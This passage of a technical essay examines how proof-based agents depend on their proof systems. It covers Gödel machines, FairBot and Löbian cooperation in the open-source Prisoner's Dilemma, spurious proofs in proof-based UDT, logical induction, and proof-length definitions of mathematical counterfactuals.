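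The initial searcher applies a form of Levin search to "proof techniques", programs that write proofs, instead of going through proofs in order of length. Suppose the programming language has 16 instructions, and a technique of 50 instructions writes a proof of a million bits. Having to find the technique multiplies the running time by 16⁵⁰ = 2²⁰⁰, compared with about 2^(1,000,000) for trying all proofs of that length. A long but regular proof is therefore much less of an obstacle than it is for Hutter's algorithm. However, the search now depends on the programming language as well as on the axioms. If the same technique takes 60 instructions in another language, the factor rises to 2²⁴⁰, and the search may take a trillion times longer. A machine with a limited lifetime may then never find the improvement.

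One of Schmidhuber's examples shows how what the machine can prove depends on its axioms. Suppose the initial problem solver is AIXItl, which receives no reward during its long preparation, and the environment gives a reward for every press of a lever. With suitable axioms about the lever, the machine can quickly prove that it should interrupt the preparation and start pressing. If the axioms allow environments in which pressing the lever is disastrous, that proof may not exist, and the preparation continues.

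Schmidhuber calls the axiom system "a defining parameter" of a Gödel machine, and acknowledges that the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove because its axioms are too weak. He suggests the machine might speed up its search by adding previously derived theorems to its axioms. That can shorten later proofs, but it doesn't make any new improvement provable.

Schmidhuber also argues that the machine can escape the huge constants in Levin's and Hutter's methods, which he puts at typically far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because it can rewrite the code that causes them. But it must first find a proof that the rewrite is useful, and until then it depends on the speed of the initial searcher. Schmidhuber answers the objection that some improvements have no proof by saying that in such cases "humans cannot do much either". But these improvements lack only a proof from the machine's own axioms. People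 can adopt a stronger axiom, or they can test a new program without a proof and keep it if it works better.

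## Do agents that act on proofs depend on the proof system?

A Gödel machine searches for proofs about its own code. Open-source game theory studies programs that read each other's code and search for proofs about each other. The usual example is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which two programs read each other's source code before choosing to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

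Defecting yields 1 more than cooperating against any fixed choice by the opponent. But an opponent that reads a program's code can base its choice on that code. CliqueBot, for example, cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies cooperate, and an author who replaced one of them with a defector would get 1 instead of 2. This cooperation is fragile, because adding a comment to either program makes both defect.

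### Cooperation by Löb's theorem

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a less fragile program, FairBot, which cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. If PA proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate back.

FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, a result that Barasz and colleagues credit to Vladimir Slepnev. This is harder to see, because each copy's proof search seems to depend on the other's succeeding first, so one might expect both to fail. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report that about 95% of some 100 computer science students and faculty predicted defection for a version with a proof limit.

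The proof uses Löb's theorem: if a theory T proves "if P is provable in T, then P", then T proves P. This is because if we add not-P to T as an axiom, the extended theory proves that P is not provable in T, which is equivalent to the extended theory being consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So not-P contradicts T, and T proves P. Conversely, *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Gödel's theorem is the special case of Löb's in which P is a contradiction.

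Let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By FairBot's definition, if PA proves P, then P is true. PA can prove this implication because it follows from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves P, so both searches succeed.

The same argument can produce defection. Critch and colleagues consider a program, here called CupodBot, that defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other if their proof limit is large enough, even though the program sounds friendlier than FairBot.

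### FairBots with different theories

Suppose one FairBot searches for proofs in a theory S and the other in a theory T, and both theories extend PA. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B "the second cooperates with the first". Then A is true exactly when S proves B, and B is true exactly when T proves A.

If PA proves "A and B", then S proves B and T proves A, because both contain PA. Both programs then cooperate, so "A and B" is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem PA proves "A and B". That proof is also valid in S and T, so both programs find the proofs they search for.

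This does not depend on the axioms that S and T add to PA. Barasz and colleagues remark that the two theories may even contradict each other. A FairBot that uses PA + not-Con(PA) cooperates with one that uses PA + Con(PA).

The false axiom matters against other opponents. If PA is consistent, so is PA + not-Con(PA), by Gödel's second theorem, but the added axiom is false. Barasz and colleagues represent agents as formulas of arithmetic, and an agent cooperates if its formula is true, so we can define an opponent that cooperates with everyone if PA is inconsistent and defects otherwise. A FairBot that uses PA + not-Con(PA) proves from the added axiom that this opponent cooperates, so it cooperates and gets 0, while the opponent defects and gets 3. A FairBot that uses PA finds no such proof and defects.

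An opponent that always halts can't exploit FairBot in this way as long as FairBot uses a consistent extension of PA. If the opponent defects, a record of its run gives a proof in that theory that it defects, and a consistent theory can't also prove that it cooperates. For example, suppose the opponent looks for a proof of a contradiction in PA that is at most a million symbols long, and defects if it finds none. PA + not-Con(PA) proves that PA has a contradiction, but it also proves that no proof of one is that short, so it proves that the opponent defects. If an opponent's action instead depends on an undecidable sentence, FairBot needs a theory that is right about that sentence.

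A theory can also be too weak. FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it and PA + Con(PA) proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it.

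FairBot meets the second condition, but only because of the extra axiom. It defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can't prove that no such proof exists, since an inconsistent PA would prove everything. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copy, and each program would get a payoff of 1 instead of 2.

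### Proofs of limited length

FairBot_k is the practical version of FairBot that checks only proofs of at most k symbols. When k is small, it finds no proof that its copy cooperates, so it defects. Critch (2016) proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that the copies cooperate once k is large enough.

His theorem makes three assumptions about the proof system. It can represent every computable function, it can write a number k in about log k symbols, and it allows abbreviations. Let E(n) be a computable bound on how many symbols the system needs to prove that a given proof of n symbols exists. Let f(k) be a computable limit that eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of E(c log k), for every constant c. If the system proves

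for every k: if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k),

then there is a threshold such that the system proves p(k) for all k above it. For FairBot, p(k) is "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k" and f(k) is k.

The proof of the theorem constructs the statement ψ(k), "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)", where g(k) grows faster than log k but much more slowly than f(k). Suppose ψ(k) has such a proof. The system can then prove, in at most E(g(k)) symbols, that this proof exists. Combining the two proofs gives a proof of p(k) within f(k) symbols, so p(k) is true by assumption. This argument gives one proof of fixed length that ψ(k) holds for all large k. Applying that proof to a particular k adds only about log k symbols, so ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, and p(k) follows.

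Whether a threshold exists can depend on notation. If a system had no shorter way to write k than a row of k successor symbols, the sentence "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k" would have more than k symbols. No proof of it could fit within the limit, so the copies would defect for every k.

Whether the theorem applies also depends on how fast E grows. If E(n) = n, then E(log₂ k) is below k for every k. If E(n) = n¹⁶, it stays below k only once k exceeds about 3 × 10³². If E(n) = 2ⁿ, then E(log₂ k) equals k, and the theorem doesn't apply. These figures leave out all the constants, so they aren't the actual thresholds for cooperation.

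Critch thought it reasonable to expect E to be linear in real theorem provers. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in Lean that a polynomial of degree 16 is enough for E in a specific system, PA with two extra symbols for the actions. The proof of this bound takes up about 96,000 of their 159,000 lines.

Any polynomial satisfies the growth condition, so switching between systems with polynomial overhead doesn't affect whether FairBots with large enough limits cooperate. Switching can still affect what they do at a given limit, as with AIXItl, because the shortest proof of cooperation may fit within the limit in one system but not in the other. Stronger axioms could have the same effect as a more concise system.

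Critch also covers pairs of different programs with different limits. Proofs about longer code take more symbols, so each program raises its limit according to the length ℓ of its opponent's code. His theorem guarantees cooperation between large enough programs if the increase is more than 6f(2^ℓ), for a suitable f. With a linear E, we can take f(k) = (log₂ k)², so an opponent of 1,000 characters requires an increase of about 6 million symbols. With E(n) = n¹⁶, we can take f(k) = (log₂ k)¹⁷, and the same opponent requires about 6 × 10⁵¹ symbols. Smaller increases may also work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

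### Is the threshold an ordinary number?

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, objected to an earlier draft of Critch's paper. First-order axioms such as PA's can't exclude non-standard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. Stevens accepted that the theorem might be true, but worried that the threshold might be one of these non-standard numbers. In that case, no FairBot we could run would have a large enough limit.

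The worry doesn't apply to the theorem as later papers state it. The published version is in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch 2019). Critch and colleagues restate a special case in which the threshold is a natural number chosen outside the formal system. For each ordinary k above that threshold, p(k) has an ordinary finite proof. FairBot searches actual strings of symbols, and whether a string is a proof doesn't depend on which model one considers. Duclaux and colleagues checked a theorem of the same form in Lean.

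Neither paper calculates the threshold, so the worry remains in practice. An exhaustive search would also be far too slow. But Critch and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't depend on the search order, and that two FairBots would finish in a fraction of a second if they tried the right proof first. Critch and colleagues conjecture that versions with a heuristic search could cooperate on an ordinary computer.

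### Outcomes that depend on exact lengths

Critch and colleagues couldn't determine what happens when FairBot_k meets CupodBot with the same limit. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, which suggests that they choose opposite actions. But a proof system may treat the two words differently, for instance by encoding one as a longer string.

Duclaux and colleagues designed their system so that exchanging the two action symbols turns every proof into another proof of the same length. Either both programs find a proof, then, or neither does. If both did, FairBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, which is impossible because no opponent can exploit FairBot. So neither finds a proof, and FairBot defects while CupodBot cooperates, for every k. The argument doesn't carry over to a system without this symmetry.

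Other outcomes remain open even in the system used by Duclaux and colleagues. CupodTrollBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent is CupodBot. Against FairBot its search fails, so it cooperates. To cooperate back, FairBot_k needs a proof of at most k symbols that a search through all proofs of at most k symbols fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof would yield another, about k symbols long, that the system has no proof of a contradiction of up to about k symbols. Friedman and Pudlak's lower bound doesn't rule out a proof that short, and Duclaux and colleagues know of no result that settles the matter. Of the 78 pairings among their twelve programs, 9 depend on questions of this kind. If FairBot's limit were raised far enough while CupodTrollBot's stayed the same, FairBot would find a proof and cooperate, because a finite search can always be written out in full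 as a proof.

### Cooperation without Löb's theorem

James Payor found a lemma that can replace Löb's theorem in some of these arguments. Critch presents it in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. Write □x for "x is provable". The lemma says that if a theory proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x. The proof has six lines:

1. x → (□x → x), by logic
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption
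4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3
5. □(□x → x), because the theory proves line 4
6. x, from lines 3 and 5

Löb's theorem starts from the simpler assumption □x → x, but its usual proof needs a specially constructed self-referential sentence like ψ. According to Critch, a cooperation argument takes about 6 lines with Payor's lemma and about 18 if it includes a proof of Löb's theorem.

To use the lemma, let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". Each member cooperates if it can prove □x → x, where □x now means that x is provable in every member's theory. The members may use different theories as long as they all extend PA. As with two FairBots, the proof uses only what the theories have in common.

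We can work out a version with proof limits, in which each program cooperates if it finds a proof of at most b symbols that "if x has a proof of at most a symbols, then x". Adding a few lines to a proof of x gives a proof of this conditional. So if b exceeds a by enough to cover those lines, the system can prove the conditional as in line 4. The programs cooperate once that proof fits within b symbols. Unlike Critch's argument, this one never requires the system to prove that a particular proof exists, so it doesn't involve E.

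But b can't be too large either. Against DefectBot, x is false and has no proof. PA can prove that x has no proof of length a or less, using Pudlak's polynomial-length proofs of finite consistency. If this proof has length at most b, the program can prove the conditional because its "if" part is false, and it cooperates with DefectBot. The version without limits avoids this problem, because PA can't prove of any sentence that it has no proof at all. In a comment on Critch's post, Payor suggests a program that tries longer and longer proofs and always sets a slightly higher limit inside the conditional than for the search. He claims that two such programs cooperate if their limits are large enough.

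Payor had hoped to avoid Löb's theorem. In *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, he lists five designs for proof-based cooperation, but he concedes that their core mechanism "really does echo Löb's theorem", and he derives the theorem by the same method.

### Choosing an action by proof

FairBot looks for a proof of one fixed statement. An agent can also use proofs to compare its options. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes one such algorithm, proof-based UDT (updateless decision theory). The algorithm goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome o and each action a, it checks whether PA proves "if the agent takes a, the outcome is o", and it takes the first action for which such a proof exists.

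Against an identical copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the algorithm first looks for a way to get a payoff of 3. There is none, because the copy always makes the same choice. It then finds a proof that cooperating leads to a payoff of 2, and cooperates.

The weak point is the word "if", because in logic "if the agent takes a, the outcome is o" is true whenever the agent doesn't take a. If PA proves that the agent won't take a, it also proves this statement for every outcome o. Such proofs are called spurious.

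Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which three actions, High, Med and Low, lead to outcomes 3, 2 and 1. They ask the algorithm to find the best action for a program that always chooses Low. PA proves that this program doesn't choose Med, so it also proves that if the program chooses Med, the outcome is 3. If the algorithm considers Med before High, it recommends Med. If it considers High first, it correctly recommends High, but only because of the order.

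The same effect appears in a program studied by Critch and colleagues, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They expected it to cooperate with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every program once its proof-length limit is large enough. A proof that the program defects also proves the conditional, whatever the opponent does, because it shows that "I cooperate" is false. The program defects if it can prove the conditional, and the bounded Löb theorem guarantees that such a proof exists.

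Proof-based UDT avoids the problem when it evaluates its own actions. If PA proved that the agent won't take a, it would also prove that a leads to the best outcome. The agent would then take a, which is impossible if PA is consistent, or another action that PA proves leads to the best outcome. *A different angle on UDT* likewise attributes the absence of harmful spurious proofs to the order in which the algorithm considers outcomes.

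Without that order, a valid proof can mislead the agent. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that receives a proof from outside and acts on it if it is valid. Suppose action 1 pays 5, action 2 pays 10, and a malicious searcher looks only for a proof of "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 5, and if it takes action 2, it gets 0". If such a proof exists, the agent receives it and takes action 1, which makes both conditionals true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof does exist, so the agent gets 5 instead of 10. If an agent acts on the first proof it finds that ranks its actions, its choice may depend on the notation and the search order, because these affect whether the spurious proof comes before one that ranks action 2 higher.

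One safeguard, known as "playing chicken with the universe", is for the agent to take any action it can prove it won't take. It searches for such proofs before comparing outcomes, and acts immediately if it finds one. PA would then have proved a false statement about a computation that halts, so no such proof exists if PA is consistent. Benson-Tilsen shows in *UDT with Known Search Order* that this rule is the only way to guarantee optimal behaviour for a class of simple agents that know the order in which they search. With a proof limit, the rule excludes only proofs within that limit, so the agent should search further for proofs about its own action than for proofs about outcomes.

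An agent that avoids spurious proofs can still choose badly if its axioms are too weak to prove what its actions lead to. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent that can take a safe 5 or an action that pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise. The agent takes the 5 if it searches for proofs in PA, but would take the other action if it searched in PA + Con(PA). *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* states that, for an idealised class of agents and problems that involve only provability, optimal behaviour requires only a strong enough consistency axiom. This holds both for agents that play chicken and for those that consider the best outcomes first.

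More proof power can also hurt an agent. Suppose a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it finds a proof of at most N symbols that the agent will take only that box. The agent can take just the closed box or also take an open box that contains $1,000. The agent uses proof-based UDT with a limit large enough for it to write out the predictor's entire search.

If the predictor proved that the agent takes only the closed box, the agent could prove that the closed box is full and that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. It would then take both, and the predictor's proof would be wrong. So a predictor with sound axioms finds no such proof and leaves the box empty. The agent proves this, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. A one-line program that always takes only the closed box gets $1,000,000 if N is large enough to allow the short proof of what it does. Giving the predictor stronger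 true axioms wouldn't help the agent, even if they made other proofs much shorter, because no true axioms can prove that the agent takes only the closed box.

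## Can proof length define mathematical plausibility and counterfactuals?

An agent that acts only on proofs has no opinion about a statement until its search for a proof succeeds. People often judge sooner, and sometimes wrongly. In the 17th century Marin Mersenne listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 as prime, and in 1903 Frank Cole published its factors. Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* quotes the logician Haim Gaifman's remark that this belief, together with Mersenne's other beliefs about multiplication, implies that 0 = 1.

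Ordinary probability theory can't describe Mersenne's position. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, so every theorem gets probability 1, however long its proof. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

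One remedy based on proof length is to hold a limited reasoner only to the implications it could find a proof of. Gaifman's version fixes a finite set of sentences and requires consistency only along deductions whose lines all belong to that set. The rules of proof then affect what the reasoner may believe. Suppose the set contains only "if A then B", "if B then C" and "if A then C", and the reasoner is certain of the first two. In a system with the chain rule, it must also be certain of "if A then C". In a system that has to use modus ponens, the proof needs two more lines, which are outside the set, so the reasoner may doubt "if A then C".

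### Sampling sentences at random

Demski's proposal resembles the Solomonoff prior, with sentences in place of programs. A random grammar produces sentences by choosing each connective, quantifier and symbol with a fixed probability, which makes long sentences rare. A theory grows by adding these sentences one at a time, discarding any that contradict those already accepted. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the theory eventually includes it.

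The process never discards a theorem, because a theorem can't contradict a consistent set of sentences, and it eventually draws every theorem. Every theorem therefore has probability 1, and every refutable sentence has probability 0, under any grammar that can produce all sentences.

The probability of an undecidable sentence, however, depends on the grammar. Demski's symbols are numbered, and the grammar generates each digit with probability 1/11 and stops with probability 1/11. The number 7 therefore has probability 1/121, and 123 has probability 1/14,641. Renaming a predicate from 7 to 123 divides the probability of generating a sentence by 121 for each occurrence of the predicate, without changing the sentence's meaning.

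Hahn restates the process by giving each sentence a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits. If A takes 20 bits and not-A takes 21, and we ignore other sentences that would settle the question, the process is twice as likely to draw A before not-A as the reverse, so A has probability 2/3. In a notation whose basic symbol stands for the opposite property, the lengths are swapped and A has probability 1/3.

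There is also no proved counterpart of the invariance theorem here. Demski compares his prior with one based on a universal machine and conjectures that they are "exponentially equivalent", which means that for some constants α and β, if one gives a string probability q, the other gives it at least α·q^β. With β = 3 and α = 1, a probability of 2⁻²⁰ could fall to 2⁻⁶⁰ and one of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻³⁰⁰. Between two Solomonoff priors, the largest possible loss in bits would be the same in both cases. As with lambda calculus, the loss grows because a logical formula needs several symbols for each bit of a string it describes. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* gives a modified version that draws random programs for a fixed universal machine instead of random sentences, so it depends on the choice of reference machine instead of the choice of grammar.

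No algorithm can determine in general whether a set of sentences is consistent, so Demski approximates the prior by sampling. The algorithm draws sentences until it gets A or not-A, spends t steps after each draw looking for a contradiction, and discards the last sentence if it finds one. It increases t with each new sample. The share of samples that end in A approaches the exact probability of A, and any exhaustive method of searching for proofs gives the same limit.

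Before the limit, proof length matters a great deal. If the search can't find a proof of A within t steps, the algorithm treats A like any unprovable statement and assesses it by how well it fits the other statements. A reasoner using a system in which a theorem has a short proof can therefore be nearly certain of it while another, using a system in which the proof is very long, still doubts it, though they will eventually agree.

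### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share of a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and the share's price on day n is the probability the reasoner assigns to the sentence that day. A program called the deductive process outputs theorems of some theory, a few at a time. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can exploit the market. A strategy exploits the market if its gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded.

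Their algorithm for such a market relies on there being, for any trader, prices at which it would not trade. Each day the algorithm adds the next trader from a list of all polynomial-time traders, combines the orders of those added so far into those of a single large trader, and sets prices at which that trader would not trade. Someone has to choose the theory, the order in which its theorems arrive and the order of the traders. A strategy influences prices from day 10 if it is 10th on the list, but only from day 1,000,000 if it is 1,000,000th. The restriction to polynomial time is less arbitrary, since machines that simulate each other with a polynomial slowdown have the same polynomial-time strategies.

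The main theorems hold for all these choices. Prices converge, and the limits obey the laws of probability, with theorems getting probability 1 and refutable sentences 0. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the probability that the n-th digit is a 7 tends to 10%. For any computable function f, the probability on day n that the theory has no proof of a contradiction in at most f(n) symbols tends to 1.

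That last result shows that a statement can be plausible even if all its proofs are very long. If f(n) is a tower of n twos, PA's proofs of these consistency statements are at least as long as some fixed power of f(n). A logical inductor learns from the pattern and assigns the statements high probability before the proofs are available.

The logical induction criterion constrains the limiting prices of sentences that the theory leaves open, but does not determine them. For example, if the price of Con(PA) converged to zero under a deductive process for PA, a trader could buy more and more shares for a bounded sum. PA never refutes Con(PA), so those shares might still pay out, and the growing possible gain counts as exploitation under the criterion. A similar argument rules out a limit of 1. The limit must therefore lie strictly between 0 and 1, but one logical inductor may settle on 0.9 and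 another on 0.2. If Con(PA) were added as an axiom, both would converge to 1.

If the theory doesn't refute a sentence φ, the limiting probability of φ is at least C · 2^(−K_U(φ)), where C is a positive constant that depends on the inductor. If switching reference machines changes K_U by at most c bits, the bound still holds with C divided by 2ᶜ. As with the Solomonoff prior, the bound is little help in estimating the probability of a single sentence unless one knows C.

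A logical inductor's prices on any particular day are not guaranteed to be sensible. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one after any change to its prices on finitely many days, so its prices for the first million days could be nonsense. They concede that their convergence bounds are poor and call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

One limitation doesn't depend on the formalism. We might want a reasoner to become certain of a true statement about all numbers as it checks more cases. Demski and Will Sawin showed that no beliefs with a computable approximation can do this for every such statement while also satisfying a weak form of coherence and avoiding certainty about anything unproved. Logical inductors and Demski's prior don't become certain of every true statement of this kind.

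In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) also starts from fair bets on unproved statements. He applies the result to the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's idea of "semi-rigorous proofs", which would establish a theorem only with high probability, and notes that such proofs would be inherently subjective. The theorems about logical induction support this for any judgement that someone has to make by a deadline.

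### Premises that are false

Mathematical counterfactuals raise a different problem, because in logic everything follows from a false statement, yet mathematicians can sensibly say what would follow from a particular one. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be non-modular elliptic curves, but nobody would also conclude that 2 would equal 3.

The same question arises when agents reason about their own actions. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers a deterministic program in a deterministic environment. The program will take exactly one action, so "the program takes action a" is false for every other action a, and someone who knows the code can in principle refute these false statements. The spurious proofs described earlier rely on this.

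Conditional probability is not much help, because it is undefined if the premise has probability zero and can mislead even when it is defined. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, an agent would take the best action only if cosmic rays had disturbed its hardware. Conditional on taking that action, the agent has been damaged and should pay to have itself reset, though the action does no damage. *Counterfactual Induction* describes a further problem: once a logical inductor learns that a kind of premise is false, such premises are priced so low that traders can shift the probabilities conditional on them at almost no cost.

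### Contradictions that are far away

Parikh's theory of feasible numbers suggests another approach, because its short proofs are reliable about arithmetic even though the theory is inconsistent, as Carbone (1999) notes in *Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility*. In the version that Sazonov (1995) describes, sums and products of feasible numbers are feasible, but a tower of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ twos is not. Silver (1998), in *unsurveyability*, quotes Sazonov's figure of more than about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for the length of the shortest contradiction in such theories.

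The distance to the contradiction depends on the rules of proof. A calculus with lemmas can reach it in about as many rounds as the tower has levels, using the construction from the cut-elimination example, which isn't available without lemmas.

Scott Garrabrant's conjecture, from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop, applies the idea to any false premise φ. Suppose the shortest proof of "if φ then ψ" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if φ then not-ψ". Then, according to the conjecture, ψ would really be true if φ were true.

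The satisfiability problem 3SAT shows the appeal of using proof length to define counterfactuals. It is one of the hardest problems in NP, so a short proof can use the premise "3SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm" to derive P = NP. If P and NP differ, the premise is false and therefore also implies P ≠ NP. But the long proof of this second implication would have to refute the premise by proving P ≠ NP, which nobody has done.

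Garrabrant left "much shorter" vague, provisionally taking it to mean a factor of two. He also left the proof system open on purpose. He wanted to exclude counterexamples where PA can't prove the relevant implication, a stronger system proves it quickly, and that quick proof is the reason for rejecting the conjecture's conclusion.

### The counterexample

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses the agent from the previous section that can take a safe 5. In outline, the programs for the universe U and the agent A are:

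```
U:  if A = 2                           pay 5
    if A = 1 and PA is consistent      pay 10
    if A = 1 and PA is inconsistent    pay 0

A:  if PA proves "A = 1 → U = 10"      choose 1
    otherwise                          choose 2
```

The agent chooses 2. Since PA is consistent, we would say the agent would have got 10 by choosing 1. But PA proves "if A = 1, then U = 0" and doesn't prove "if A = 1, then U ≠ 0", so the conjecture's answer is 0.

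To see why PA proves this, add to PA the assumption X that A = 1 and U ≠ 0, and reason as follows:

1. U doesn't pay 0, so PA is consistent.
2. A chose 1, so its search succeeded and PA proves "A = 1 → U = 10".
3. PA can check a successful search, so PA also proves A = 1. Hence it proves U = 10, and with it X.
4. A consistent theory that proves X doesn't refute X, so PA + X is consistent.

PA + X has now proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, which means that PA refutes X. In other words, PA proves that if A = 1, then U = 0. PA also can't rule out its own inconsistency, in which case the agent's search would succeed and U would be 0. So PA doesn't prove that choosing 1 leads to anything other than 0.

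The conjecture also implies that PA would be inconsistent if the agent had chosen 1, which is hard to accept. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* traces the fault to step 2, the inference from the agent's action to the success of the proof search behind it. This inference is logically valid, but it goes from effect to cause. In a causal network, one would cut the links between an action and its causes before working out the action's effects, but nobody had an equivalent operation for proofs.

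This seems to be the kind of counterexample that Garrabrant wanted to exclude. PA can't prove "if A = 1, then U = 10", but PA + Con(PA) proves it in a few lines by reading off U's program, and we believe the answer is 10 for the same reason. Moving to PA + Con(PA) doesn't solve the general problem, though, because the same argument works against that theory once it replaces PA in both programs. Every fixed theory of this kind gets some pair of programs wrong.

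A second version needs no unprovable sentences. In this version, A checks only proofs of up to n symbols. The argument for "if A = 1, then U = 0" still works, and its length grows only like log n. PA now also proves "if A = 1, then U = 10", because a proof can trace A's run and show that it chooses 2. That proof must have more than n symbols, or A would have found it and chosen 1.

This gap is exponential, so a polynomial simulation preserves it. Suppose n is 10¹⁰⁰ and the short proof has 10,000 symbols. If a change of system can at most square a length in either direction, the short proof grows to at most 10⁸ symbols, and the long one still has at least 10⁵⁰. The conjecture's wrong answer is therefore as robust to a change of system as its right ones. The same change could easily reverse the order of two proofs with 900 and 1,000 symbols.

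### A valuation from two lengths

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* puts the assumptions we care about, even contradictory ones, into one set of axioms S. Let d_S(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from S. The valuation of φ is

ν_S(φ) = d_S(¬φ) / ( d_S(¬φ) + d_S(φ) ).

If S is consistent, theorems get 1 and refutable sentences get 0. If S is inconsistent, every sentence has both a proof and a refutation, and one whose shortest proof has 100 symbols and whose shortest refutation has 900 gets 0.9.

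For the counterexample, S consists of PA, Con(PA) and "A = 1". U = 10 follows immediately from these axioms, while proving U = 0 requires something like a proof of Gödel's second theorem. The valuation of U = 10 is therefore close to 1, which matches intuition. The revised conjecture covers agents and universes whose programs refer only to provability. Under this conjecture, the correct counterfactuals are those whose valuation is high once enough consistency axioms have been added to PA.

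The valuation behaves roughly like a probability if the contradiction is far away. Let N be the length of the shortest contradiction from S, and suppose that φ, ψ or one of their negations has a proof of n symbols. Then

ν_S(φ and ψ) + ν_S(φ and not-ψ) = ν_S(φ) + an error of order n/N.

With n = 1,000 and N = 1,000,000, the error is of order 0.001. It can be much larger if all the proofs are comparable in length to the proof of the contradiction. For example, suppose φ has a proof of N/2 symbols, an unrelated statement θ has a proof of N/3 symbols, and ψ is "φ and θ". If the proofs don't help each other, the left side is at least 6/11 + 1/4, or about 0.80, while ν_S(φ) is about 0.67.

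All valuations lie between 1/(N + 2) and (N + 1)/(N + 2). So one can say a good deal about a world in which Fermat's last theorem fails, because refuting that premise takes a very long proof, but hardly anything about a world in which 1 + 1 = 3. Naive set theory is an exception, because Russell's paradox gives it a short contradiction, yet mathematicians reasoned with it quite coherently before they noticed it. A comment on the post suggests measuring the distance a particular search method has to cover, which would make the counterfactual depend on who is reasoning about it.

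Sam Eisenstat found a counterexample to a stronger version of the revised conjecture, in which the soundness of PA (the principle that whatever PA proves is true) replaces its consistency. The counterexample uses a sentence X that has neither a short proof nor a short refutation, such as a claim about a remote digit of some sequence. Action a yields 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false, and any other action yields 5. The agent takes a only if it finds a short proof in PA that a yields 10. No such proof exists, so the agent takes another action and gets 5.

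If the agent took a, its program implies that it found the proof, and soundness implies that the proof is correct, so a yields 10. This derivation is short and works even if X is false, in which case a would actually have yielded 0. A commenter defended the answer, arguing that the agent's taking a is good evidence for X. An update to the post nevertheless describes this version as refuted.

### Adding what we already know

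Changing the axioms while keeping the same theorems is a more serious problem for these proposals than changing the rules. If φ is false and the theory T refutes it, not-φ is a theorem, so we can add it as an axiom. Both "if φ then ψ" and "if φ then not-ψ" then have proofs of a few lines, which removes the difference in proof length that was supposed to identify the real consequence.

Suppose refuting φ in T takes a million symbols, and deriving ψ from T and φ takes 200. The valuation of ψ is then about 0.9998. If not-φ is added as an axiom, deriving the contradiction might take only 300 symbols, and the valuation falls to about 0.6. If the added axiom is instead "if φ then not-ψ", which T also proves, not-ψ can rank above ψ.

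The earlier inequality for redundant axioms doesn't protect this comparison, even when the gap between the two proof lengths is large. It guarantees their order only if they differ by more than the length of the new axiom's own proof, which here is the length of the refutation of φ. But a few more lines turn any refutation of φ into a proof of either conditional, so the two lengths can't differ by much more than the length of that refutation.

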